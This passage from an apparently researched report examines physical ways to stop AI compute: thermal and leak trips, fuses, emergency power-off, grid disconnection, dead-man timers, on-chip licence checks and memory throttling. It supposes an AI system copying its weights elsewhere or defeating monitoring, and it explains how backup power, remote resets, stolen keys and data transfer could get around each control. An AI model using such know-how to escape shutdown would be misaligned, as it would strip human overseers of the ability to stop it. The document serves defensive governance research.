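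The system is not fail-safe against a broken sensor, because NVIDIA recommends sending someone to inspect the fault while the rack keeps running. By contrast, Lenovo's *Leakage problems* warns that in at least one of its liquid-cooled GPU servers, a pinched or damaged sensor cable may shut the server down. This is a false trip, but it errs on the safe side. After a real leak, the server will not turn on again until someone has fixed it. However, if someone installs the sensor incorrectly, the server keeps running. According to Lenovo's *Cooling*, the management page shows whether the shutdown is set to "Soft Off" or "Hard Off" and how many seconds pass before the power goes off.

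The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, divides leak responses into manual ones, such as shut-off valves, and automatic ones, such as cutting the power, closing electrically operated valves or shutting down the coolant unit. It also lists dry-break couplings, which seal when someone disconnects a hose. A spring-operated coupling is passive, but it only contains the spill and does not affect the computation.

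Manufacturers have a strong incentive to make leaks less disruptive. According to Tech Times' *Supermicro Claims 1,000x Impedance Coolant for AI Racks at Computex* (2026), Supermicro has announced a coolant that conducts electricity so poorly that a rack, which can cost more than $8 million, should keep running through a small leak. Supermicro had not published the measurements needed to check the claim. If the coolant works, it will protect equipment better, but fewer leaks will shut off the power.

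### Two cooling failures in 2026

On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop disabled the cooling in a data centre in the Netherlands that hosts Google services. According to Google Cloud's (2026) timeline, the drop knocked out the controller for the chillers, so the pumps that circulate chilled water never received the signal to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. A second cooling source was unavailable because of construction work.

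The fault occurred at 16:24 Pacific time. At 17:32, six clusters of storage machines shut themselves down because of the heat. The hall reached 44°C at 18:29, above the machines' safe limit. Engineers for one of the affected services began turning off servers and network equipment at 19:00, and by 19:55 they had shut down everything they could reach over the network. The cooling recovered at 21:05, after staff switched the pumps to manual.

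These were cloud, database and storage services, not AI training clusters, and the hall took hours to overheat, whereas a liquid-cooled chip might take seconds. But the incident still allows a useful comparison of automatic and manual shutdown. The storage clusters stopped automatically almost an hour and a half before engineers began turning off the other equipment. The engineers also needed a working network to reach the machines, while built-in thermal trips work without one. Google has since promised to improve the automatic triggering of shutdowns when temperatures rise quickly.

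Two months earlier, in May, a cooling failure at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Virginia interrupted cloud services. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* quotes the company's explanation that machines had failed "due to the loss of power during a thermal event". AWS restored power to some equipment within several hours but needed more cooling before it could safely restart the rest. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was down for about seven hours. It is unclear from this explanation whether a protective device or a person cut the power, so the case is weak evidence about thermal trips, but it does show that restarting hot equipment can take much longer than stopping it.

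### What a passive thermal stop would look like

Ordinary appliances contain several kinds of thermal cut-out that need no electronics. The hardware safeguards that Ho asked for in 2025 did not include any thermal cut-out, but three of these kinds could in principle work on an accelerator.

A fusible link is a metal alloy that melts at a known temperature and breaks a circuit. Rose's metal, an alloy of bismuth, lead and tin, melts at roughly 94 to 98°C, close to the shutdown temperatures of the GPUs in the table. Firmware cannot change the melting point because it depends on the alloy's composition.

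A bimetal switch could do the same job, as could a resistor made of a plastic or ceramic whose resistance rises a thousandfold or more over a narrow temperature range. The resistor reduces the current to a very small amount but does not completely break the circuit.

The obvious place for any of these is on the cold plate, as near as possible to the chip, but interrupting the chip's power there is difficult. At roughly one volt, a 1,000-watt accelerator draws about 1,000 amperes, far more than a small thermal switch can carry. Interrupting the supply to the whole tray is easier because the current is lower. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, each compute tray in its 72-GPU rack has four GPUs and receives power at about 50 volts. If each GPU draws 1.2 kilowatts, as at Meta's site, the four need about 96 amperes. A switch for that current would still be bulky, and it would have to extinguish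 the arc that forms when direct current is interrupted.

A much smaller switch could sit in the control wire that carries the signal keeping the chip's voltage regulators on. Opening the switch would cut the signal and turn the regulators off. This design is cheap, and a broken wire would also turn the regulators off. But the regulators are active devices, and firmware can configure some digital regulators to ignore the wire, so the final step would again depend on software.

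Passive devices are also slow. A switch clamped to the cold plate must itself warm up before it trips. While the plate heats steadily, the switch's temperature lags the plate's by up to the heating rate multiplied by the switch's response time. At 5.2 K per second, a switch with a five-second response time could lag by about 26 K. The chip's own sensors are in the silicon and would react much sooner.

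Bimetal switches also commonly vary by several degrees from one to the next, which is as large as the whole gap between slowdown and shutdown on the GPUs in the table. A switch set below the chip's throttling temperature would trip on hot days or during heavy but harmless work. A switch set higher might never trip while throttling worked, because throttling can hold the temperature below the set point. In practice, a passive cut-out would be a last backup for a chip whose own protection had failed, and the chip might already be damaged by the time the switch tripped.

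Each part has a different reset problem. Somebody has to replace a melted link, so one pump failure could mean opening hundreds of trays. The most common bimetal switches close again when they cool, which would let a stopped run restart before anyone had investigated. Versions with a reset button avoid this, but someone has to visit every tray. The plastic resistor stays hot, and therefore off, while a trickle of current flows. It recovers once someone turns the power off and lets it cool, so anyone who can switch the tray off and on remotely could reset it.

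A person could deliberately trigger such a cut-out by closing the coolant valves by hand and letting the chips overheat. But throttling might keep the chips running slowly for a long time, and the heat could ruin equipment worth millions of dollars. Opening the rack's breaker would be faster and wouldn't overheat the chips.

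## Fuses, breakers, emergency power-off and grid disconnection

Someone can cut a cluster's power at the rack's breaker or at other points, from the compute tray to the grid connection. The choice matters because cutting the supply upstream of the backup power leaves the computers running.

### How fuses and breakers interrupt a current

A fuse link has a small electrical resistance, R, and a current, I, heats it at a rate of I²R watts, so doubling the current produces four times the heat. At normal currents the heat escapes into the casing as fast as it appears, and the link stays below its melting point. In a short circuit the heat has no time to escape, and the link melts after roughly

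melting time = K ÷ I²

where K depends on the link's metal and thickness. If K is 40,000 ampere-squared seconds, a current of 1,000 amperes melts the link in 0.04 seconds and 2,000 amperes melts it in 0.01.

After a fuse's metal link melts, current briefly continues across the gap as an arc of hot gas. Many large fuses contain quartz sand, which puts out the arc by absorbing its heat. Alternating current makes the arc easier to put out because it regularly falls to zero, 120 times a second on the American grid. Direct current has no such zeros, so 800-volt direct-current racks need fuses and breakers made for it.

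An ordinary circuit breaker has two tripping mechanisms, and both need only the current flowing through the breaker to work. In a moderate overload, the current warms a bimetal strip until it bends far enough to release a latch, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. This can take minutes. In a short circuit, a coil carrying the same current becomes a strong enough magnet to release the latch at once, typically at five to ten times the breaker's rated current.

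The breakers on a 3-megawatt switchboard usually have electronic trip units instead. Many of these units draw their power from the current they measure, so they can work without a separate supply, but they usually depend on firmware.

Unlike a fuse, a breaker still works after it trips, and someone can close it again. Large breakers can have a motor that closes them on a remote command. Electricians padlock breakers open during maintenance to prevent this, and the same padlock would keep software from restarting a cluster.

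An electronic fuse measures the current with a sensor and uses a transistor in the same path to switch it off when it exceeds a limit, often within microseconds. In most overloads this is much faster than a metal fuse, which has to melt, and it protects delicate chips better. But a metal fuse is a better safeguard against hostile software. An electronic fuse needs power and working logic, and on many models management software can change the limit or switch the current back on. Power transistors also often fail as short circuits, which leaves the current flowing.

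Engineers choose among these devices using a time-current curve, a graph of how long a device takes to open at each current. A fuse's curve falls from hours, just above its rating, to thousandths of a second in a short circuit. An ordinary breaker's curve falls similarly, then drops abruptly at the current where the magnet takes over. Manufacturers draw each curve as a band because individual devices vary. Engineers pick devices whose bands do not overlap, so that the one nearest a fault opens first and a fault in one rack does not cut power to the whole hall.

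### A fuse as a limit on computing

Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a rack that draws 120 kilowatts needs 2,500 amperes at 48 volts but only 150 amperes at 800 volts. In a conductor of the same resistance, the larger current produces about 278 times as much heat, which is a major reason to raise the voltage. Designers of 48-volt racks divide the current among many trays, each with its own protection. At 800 volts, one modestly sized fuse could protect the whole rack.

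Suppose the fuse can carry 110 percent of its rating indefinitely and melts within two hours at 135 percent, as is typical of general-purpose American fuses, though a fuse for 800-volt direct current would have its own curve. If it is rated at 200 amperes, it is certain to melt within two hours only at 270 amperes or more, which is 216 kilowatts at 800 volts. A rack that never draws more than 120 kilowatts will never melt it, whatever model is in training, so a fuse with a sensible rating for protecting the cable is useless as an AI tripwire.

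A 110-ampere fuse could carry 121 amperes, or 97 kilowatts, indefinitely, and would melt within two hours at 148.5 amperes, or 119 kilowatts. Between those two figures, it might or might not melt. The fuse would act as a crude cap on computing, because the rack could not run steadily at full power and the operator would have to hold it to about 97 kilowatts.

A fuse is an even cruder limit during real training, because the current fluctuates over milliseconds. The fuse link responds too slowly to follow these fluctuations, so its heating depends on the average of the current's square. A rack that draws 150 amperes half the time and 50 amperes the other half, while it waits for results from other racks, heats the link as much as a steady 112 amperes would. The 110-ampere fuse could carry that indefinitely, even though the rack would reach full power in every burst.

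An operator could also adapt. Accelerators are usually least efficient near their maximum power, so cutting a rack's power by a fifth would probably slow it by less than a fifth. The operator could make up the difference with more racks, and each new generation of chips would do more computing within the same power limit. The fuse limits the sustained power of one rack, not the number of racks in a training run or the length of the run. Still, no software could make that rack exceed the limit for long, whereas a power limit in firmware offers no such guarantee.

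### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually large, red and close to an exit, that opens the breakers feeding the room. The button is mainly for firefighters, who want to shut off live equipment and the fans supplying air to the fire. The concern goes back at least to 1959, when a fire destroyed a computer installation at the Pentagon. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the US National Electrical Code, then began work on a fire standard for computer rooms.

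Article 645 of the code, which covers information technology equipment, requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room and its dedicated cooling and ventilation, and to close the dampers that limit the spread of smoke. If the room has an uninterruptible power supply, the disconnect must also cut off the batteries from the equipment. The emergency power-off button is therefore one of the few controls in a data centre designed to cut off backup power.

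Article 645 is optional. It offers easier wiring rules, particularly for cables under a raised floor, to designers who meet its conditions, one of which is installing the disconnect. A designer who follows the code's general rules instead does not have to install one. The code also has legal force only where a state or local government has adopted it.

Operators dislike the emergency power-off button because people press it by mistake. Visitors take it for a door release, contractors bump into it, and technicians set it off while testing fire alarms. One press shuts down the whole room, even though everything else in it has a backup. Outage surveys have tended to count accidental presses with other human errors, so they give no reliable rate for the button alone. Common remedies are a hinged cover, an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover, or a control that needs two separate actions.

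For decades the code put the controls at the main exit doors, where such mistakes are easy to make. The 2011 edition allowed other approved locations. It also exempted "critical operations data systems" from the remote disconnect, a category that includes systems that must run continuously for public safety, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data centre could claim the last of these. To qualify, an operator needs:

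- an approved procedure for cutting power and airflow
- qualified staff available at all times to advise firefighters
- smoke detection and an approved fire-suppression system
- suitable cables beneath any raised floor.

The operator can therefore replace the button with people and a procedure. This precedent is relevant to whether an AI safeguard would survive commercial pressure.

If a site has an emergency power-off button, its wiring determines whether it is fail-safe. In one common arrangement, a coil called a shunt trip opens the breaker when it receives current. If a wire breaks or the control power fails, the button does nothing, and nobody may notice until they need it. The alternative is an undervoltage release, which opens the breaker when its coil loses power. Cutting the wire therefore shuts off the power, but so does a loose connection. An operator who worries mainly about outages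 has good reason to choose the shunt trip, while someone designing a safeguard against a dangerous AI system would probably choose the undervoltage release.

Linking the emergency power-off buttons across a large site makes accidental shutdowns of the whole site more frequent. The Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has twenty halls. If people pressed each hall's button by mistake once in fifty years, a circuit that joined all twenty would shut down the site about once every two and a half years. With separate buttons, pressing one would cut power to only one hall, but it would still stall a training run spread across all of them, at least until the run's software restarted it without the missing machines.

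### Why the computers keep running when the grid supply stops

Grid disconnection is attractive as a last resort because a utility can do it from outside, without the data centre operator's help. However, data centres are better prepared for it than for any other way of cutting their power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the usual backup equipment in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A central uninterruptible power supply typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts. Instead of batteries, some sites use a spinning flywheel, which drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

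Other operators put small battery units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. These are downstream of every breaker in the hall, so the servers keep running after the breakers open until the batteries are empty. That probably takes minutes, which is tolerable for most purposes but could matter if an AI agent were copying itself elsewhere.

Generators can run for as long as someone delivers fuel. A site with its own power plant may hardly need the grid, so stopping the site means either disconnecting the grid and shutting down the plant, or opening a breaker downstream of where all the sources meet.

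| Where someone cuts the supply | What happens to the accelerators |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | They keep running on batteries, then on generators or the site's own power plant |
| Hall switchboard downstream of the central batteries | They stop, unless the racks contain batteries |
| Emergency power-off that also disconnects the batteries | They stop throughout the room |
| Breaker or fuse for one rack | That rack stops, and a run across many racks stalls until software restarts it |

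The exceptions are sites without backup for their accelerators, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta.

### 1,500 megawatts lost in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back in service, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, because the data centres' own protection moved them to backup power. The grid's protection worked correctly every time, and according to NERC, the utility's equipment caused none of the lost demand.

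Most of the demand, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected at the third voltage dip, about 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Some data centres count voltage disturbances, and if there are three within a minute, they transfer to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), a set of slides for NERC, calls this "3 strikes you're out".

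The counting scheme looks a lot like what an AI tripwire would have to be. It acts on a physical condition without human approval, and a person must then reset it. Operators accept it, as they accept automatic power cuts for leaks, but it keeps the computers on, whereas an AI tripwire would turn them off.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service, according to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest and East Coast. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, and the resulting rise in voltage caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to do the same. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in its history. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

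This is strong evidence that cutting the grid supply will not stop a well-equipped data centre. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes how a building's batteries take the load at that moment, the generators get their start signal, and "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

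Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong in these events. Companies had copied reference designs from one campus to another, so thousands of devices with similar settings responded together. If every cluster in a region had the same AI tripwire, one harmless disturbance could likewise stop them all.

### Rules against disconnecting without warning

A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation, which raises its frequency and voltage. In a 2024 incident, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment supporting the voltage. NERC judged that neither had reached a worrying level but warned that the danger would grow as data centres did.

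On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes it as only the third in NERC's history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to data centres dropping off or oscillating within seconds, which left little or no time to respond.

The alert itself, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for the companies that plan and run the grid. They should:

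1. collect detailed data about each data centre, including its backup equipment and protective settings
2. study how much demand could disappear at once, and what would follow
3. review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use
4. test new sites before they enter service, if possible with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal while the computers run
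5. make sure that ordinary faults do not disconnect data centres, and work with their owners to improve "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a disturbance
6. install recorders that capture what each site does during a fault
7. set up communication with data centres, so that grid operators can give them instructions in an emergency.

Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves are voluntary and carry no penalties.

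In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. PJM doesn't expect the ride-through requirements themselves until 2027. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the first proposed standards would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. The draft criteria in May had lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60,000 volts. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

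Texas moved faster. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that the state's Public Utility Commission voted unanimously on 9 July for ride-through rules meant to prevent cascading blackouts. The rules took effect on 1 August.

A tripwire that stopped a cluster without warning could conflict with these rules, depending on how regulators word them. The practical risk from a single site seems modest. An abrupt stop at Meta's 150-megawatt site would remove a tenth of the load that the grid lost in 2024 without serious trouble, although the effect on nearby equipment might be greater. Stopping many sites together, or one campus that draws several gigawatts, would be much riskier. A stop on that scale would need to happen in steps, perhaps one hall at a time, and grid operators would need advance notice.

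### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas also wants to be able to disconnect data centres. During a winter storm in February 2021, its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered cuts of about 10,500 megawatts at the worst point. Energy executive Travis Kavulla told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which took effect on 20 June 2025, is partly a response to this kind of failure.

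The law contains three arrangements for reducing demand. The compulsory arrangement applies during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that utilities must cut off customers. Before connecting a new customer to the high-voltage transmission network, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for reducing that customer's demand in that emergency. The requirement covers sites connected after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Utility Dive reports a threshold of 75 megawatts, but this part of the law sets no minimum size.

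Another provision covers large sites with enough backup generation for at least half their demand. The law sets the size threshold at 75 megawatts, but regulators can lower it. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options, it can have the utility require such a site either to reduce its demand or to run its generators, so the owner may be able to comply without stopping any accelerators. Under the last arrangement, which is voluntary, ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand and must give them at least 24 hours' notice.

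The law requires a physical capability that an AI safeguard could use, but only a shortage of electricity activates it, regardless of what the computers are doing. A site that switches to backup power also relieves the grid as much as one that shuts down.

The Texas commission went further in a July 2026 decision under the law. Utility Dive reports that it approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site be able to drop its entire load within 30 minutes during a grid emergency, through a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice where practicable. The developer, Crusoe, and the planned operator, Ensign, had argued that forcing the whole site offline was disproportionate.

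Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks this kind of site now essentially needs enough backup power to carry its whole load without the grid for a meaningful time, though he calls this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule that makes data centres easier to disconnect will also lead their owners to install backup power that keeps them running after disconnection.

Texas's request that data centres disconnect is compatible with NERC's request that they stay connected, because under both the grid operator decides when to reduce demand. A breaker that opened on the grid operator's order would leave that decision with the operator, but a fuse or thermal cut-out that tripped by itself would not.

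### Using the power supply as an AI safeguard

One proposal would adapt these arrangements for AI safety. Governments would decide in advance who may order a dangerous AI site to stop, on what evidence and for how long. Sites would agree on emergency procedures before connecting to the grid, and officials would find out what physical shutdown controls each site already had.

For each site, officials would need to know:

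- who can operate the controls, and whether they work over a network or only by hand
- whether backup power would keep the computers running
- whether staff could stop the risky work without stopping hospitals, banks or telephone services that use the same building
- whether anything would restart the machines automatically
- whether a sudden stop would damage equipment or destroy evidence.

Most elements of grid disconnection have precedents. Hydro-Québec can require its blockchain customers to cut the relevant demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners when electricity ran short. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to refuse a grid connection to data centres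 that withheld information about their ownership, finances and water use. In these cases officials acted to protect electricity supplies and communities, and did not have to judge whether a computation was dangerous.

Grid planners may soon collect some of this information anyway. NERC wants them to ask whether a site will train AI, run finished models, mine cryptocurrency or provide ordinary computing, and in what proportions. It also wants a fresh review if the use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. But planners would use the answers to predict electrical behaviour, and a site's owner could answer truthfully without disclosing anything about the model.

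The best argument for the proposal is that an AI system that could defeat its monitoring programs would still need power, fuel, cooling and perhaps someone willing to close a breaker. Securing all of these might delay it and give people more time to notice. The argument is weaker where backup power is automatic, because the generators would start after a grid cut without the system having to persuade anyone. For the argument to hold, the shutdown must also cut backup power and prevent an automatic restart, so padlocking the breaker open could matter as much as ordering it opened.

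Attackers can also target physical controls. In 2017, operators of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia discovered malware, later called Triton, in the computers designed to shut the plant down safely. Malware cannot reach a control that works only by hand, but it needs someone on site who is willing to use it.

The proposal's supporters concede that it has considerable limits. Cutting power can also stop vital services in the same building. A determined operator could use private generators, spread the work across several sites or move it abroad, and small, efficient systems may never need enough power to attract attention. Governments could abuse both the information and the authority to disconnect. Electricity regulators are not equipped to judge AI models, so another body would have to make that decision and pass it on.

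It is also unclear who could order a data centre to be disconnected. PJM wanted new large users either to bring extra power supplies or to risk losing power first in an emergency. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC rejected that part of the plan and left the states to decide which customers lose power first. If a grid operator cannot single out data centres during a power shortage, it is unlikely to have the authority to disconnect one because of the AI model inside it.

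## Timers, licence circuits and tamper switches that stop chips by default

Another group of proposals would make chips stop working unless people keep approving their use, whereas disconnecting a data centre requires somebody to give an order and somebody to carry it out. To approve continued use, a person could reset a timer or an authority could issue thousands of digital permits. Some designs also disable a chip when someone tries to open it.

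### A timer in the power supply

The simplest proposal is a dead-man switch on a mechanical timer, which cuts power to a group of GPUs unless a person resets it. It is meant for cases where the people responsible for a cluster have lost control of it, or the staff who should stop it have disappeared. Staff who notice a danger and can still reach the switchboard would open the breaker instead, because that is quicker.

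The delay depends on how often someone must reset the timer and how long people take to notice the danger. If T is the reset interval and d is the time before anyone notices:

longest delay = d + T

People who notice a problem at once will wait, on average, half the timer's interval for the power to go off. If they take a week to notice, as OpenAI did in July, a weekly timer could leave the power on for up to two weeks and a daily timer for up to eight days.

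If staff missed one reset in a thousand, a weekly timer would stop a healthy run about once in 19 years, a daily timer about once in three years, and an hourly timer almost nine times a year. A second keyholder who could also reset the timer would make missed resets much rarer, but the timer would then cut the power only if both people refused to reset it. If every reset took both keys, either person could stop the cluster by refusing or by falling ill.

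Operators would also be tempted to add a remote reset, which would save regular trips to the switchboard but give software control of the timer.

A bigger objection is that the timer, like any power cut, does not affect a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. If a model's weights, the numbers that define it, take up one terabyte, they could be copied over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours, well before a weekly timer ran out. If the operator limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months. The timer therefore needs to be combined with a limit on outgoing data, and that limit also needs protection from the model.

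The timer seems useful even to an operator who could reliably prevent copying, although some critics argue that such an operator would hardly need it. A model confined to one site can still do harm through its ordinary connections, and the operator may want a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the software confining it.

### Licences that the chip checks

A timer that is separate from the chips stays behind if someone steals them. Licensing schemes try to solve this by building the dead-man switch into the accelerator. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that operate only with a valid licence. They suggest that governments might want this if the risks grew serious enough, or for chips going to less trusted buyers. RAND, a research organisation, has proposed a milder version. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level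 Governance of AI Compute* (2026), RAND's scheme would reduce GPUs to 1 percent of their normal performance when their licence expired. RAND compares it to a commercial Intel product that unlocks processor features under licence.

Firmware could check the licences, and that would be the quickest version to deploy. But an attacker might then have to defeat only one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each chip instead. Each block is a small circuit that controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks work as follows:

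1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, that it will use only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces, and its owner sends them to an authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a secret key. The result is a licence that fits only that nonce.
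5. The block checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The nonce is a random challenge that prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, and Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about one in 10²⁵. The public key can check licences but cannot create them, so the chip holds no secret to steal.

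Petrie chose a dead-man design, in which a chip can stop without receiving a signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. Petrie also uses 0.5 percent as the blocks' share of the chip's area, which is reasonable if their transistors are packed about as densely as those in the rest of the chip.

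### What thousands of blocks protect against

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks in his design without damaging the chip. He says this reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to succeed. He considers several kinds of attack, including reusing licences, disturbing the circuits while they work, altering them physically and stealing the authoriser's keys.

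Having many blocks is a good defence against attacks that must defeat them one at a time, but a much weaker one against a flaw they all share or a stolen signing key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Signing a licence could also require several independent parties to cooperate.

Having so many blocks also makes false trips more likely. A single block that wrongly halts could make the chip unusable, whereas one that wrongly permits an operation does little harm because thousands of others can still halt the chip. If one block in a million wrongly halted, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain one, or roughly 830 of the 83,000 GPUs at Meta's site. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage such faults as they do in a chip's other circuits.

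Because the allowance starts at zero, every chip needs a new licence after even a brief power cut. Software that closed a breaker again therefore could not restart the run without the authoriser's approval. Staff would also need that approval after an accidental power cut. Each block needs its own licence, so Meta's site would need 830 million signatures before all its GPUs worked again.

The authoriser must choose how long a licence lasts, just as someone setting a timer must choose its interval. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. But a chip could then keep working for days after the authoriser decided to stop it. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner could also save some up by leaving a chip idle. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) identifies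 this weakness in chips that measure their usage by counting cycles, and suggests requiring usage reports.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop people from using chips without permission. His main example of an attacker is a secret private project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. But if a licensed company is training a dangerous model, its chips have valid licences and will keep working until somebody notices the danger and convinces the authoriser to refuse the next renewal. Petrie does not specify who the authoriser should be, but he mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement.

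The design exists only on paper, and Petrie reports no prototype or simulation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough idea of how long any change to the chips themselves would take. It allows one to four years to add the change to all the leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers began in late 2026, the switch would be complete some time between 2030 and 2034. The change would also need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA, which publicly opposes building kill switches into its chips.

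### Slowing the chip through its memory

Halting a chip is a drastic response to a late licence or an uncertain warning. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes work with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff at Princeton University on a way to slow AI workloads without stopping the chip. It focuses on memory because a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly.

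A GPU has a large main memory, a faster store called the L2 cache that all its cores share, and a small, very fast "shared memory" inside each core. The researchers chose four controls:

- **L2 size.** The GPU stops putting new data in part of the cache and has to fetch more from main memory.
- **L2 latency.** Each request waits for extra clock cycles before it enters the cache.
- **L2 bandwidth.** The cache sends out responses less often.
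- **Shared-memory ports.** Sections of the memory inside each core have to take turns, although they could normally work at the same time.

The controls use types of circuit that chip designers already understand. The researchers estimate that each control would add no more than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a negligible number on a modern GPU.

They tested the controls on an A100 GPU simulated cycle by cycle. The simulated GPU ran already trained language models, which first read the user's prompt and then write the answer one small piece at a time. The table shows how much performance each of these two phases lost when the researchers cut a resource to one-eighth of normal or, for latency, increased it eightfold.

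| Control | Loss while reading | Loss while writing | Time to settle after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | No figure |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

No single control slows both phases severely, so an operator would need at least two of them. The L2 size control takes longest to settle because data already in the closed part of the cache stays there until other data replaces it. Even so, 80,000 cycles last only about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed of 1,410 megahertz. (The paper says about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be a slip.)

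The controls were also fairly selective. They generally caused much smaller losses on six programs for other kinds of work, such as graphics and scientific computing, except for one physics program that also relies on shared memory. By contrast, switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything. Selectivity would matter if the same chips also did work that people needed to continue.

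If training slowed by 80 percent, a 90-day run would take five times as long, or about 15 months. Under RAND's scheme, with performance at 1 percent of normal, it would take almost 25 years, which is effectively a shutdown.

### What the simulation leaves open

The simulation did not include training. The three controls that slowed prompt reading would probably slow training as well, because both tasks multiply large tables of numbers. But training has further steps that were not simulated, including the exchange of results among thousands of chips. In a real cluster, throttling only a few chips might slow the whole run, unless the operator removed them.

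The researchers expect the controls to work on newer GPUs too, though perhaps not as well, but nobody has shown this on a physical chip. They also argue that software could not get around the controls, partly because their test programs already adapt well to limited resources. However, they assume that no software can reach the controls and that nobody can alter the chip. The simulation did not test either assumption, and it did not include an AI system trying to defeat the controls.

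Ma and Forzani leave detection to others but mention two possibilities. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, though this would depend on progress in understanding how models work internally. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed trigger, which the chip could check with something like Petrie's security blocks.

If slowing the GPU depends on a message from outside, someone can keep it at full speed by blocking that message. Designers could avoid this by making slow operation the default and allowing full speed only with a current licence, as in RAND's scheme. The throttle would then be a dead-man switch, and an administrative mistake would slow the cluster without stopping it.

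### Enclosures that erase their keys

All these circuits are useful only while they stay connected and intact. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 review, distinguishes two kinds of protection: tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, and tamper-responsive hardware, which reacts automatically. Tamper-responsive hardware can delete sensitive information such as cryptographic keys (zeroisation) or permanently destroy itself.

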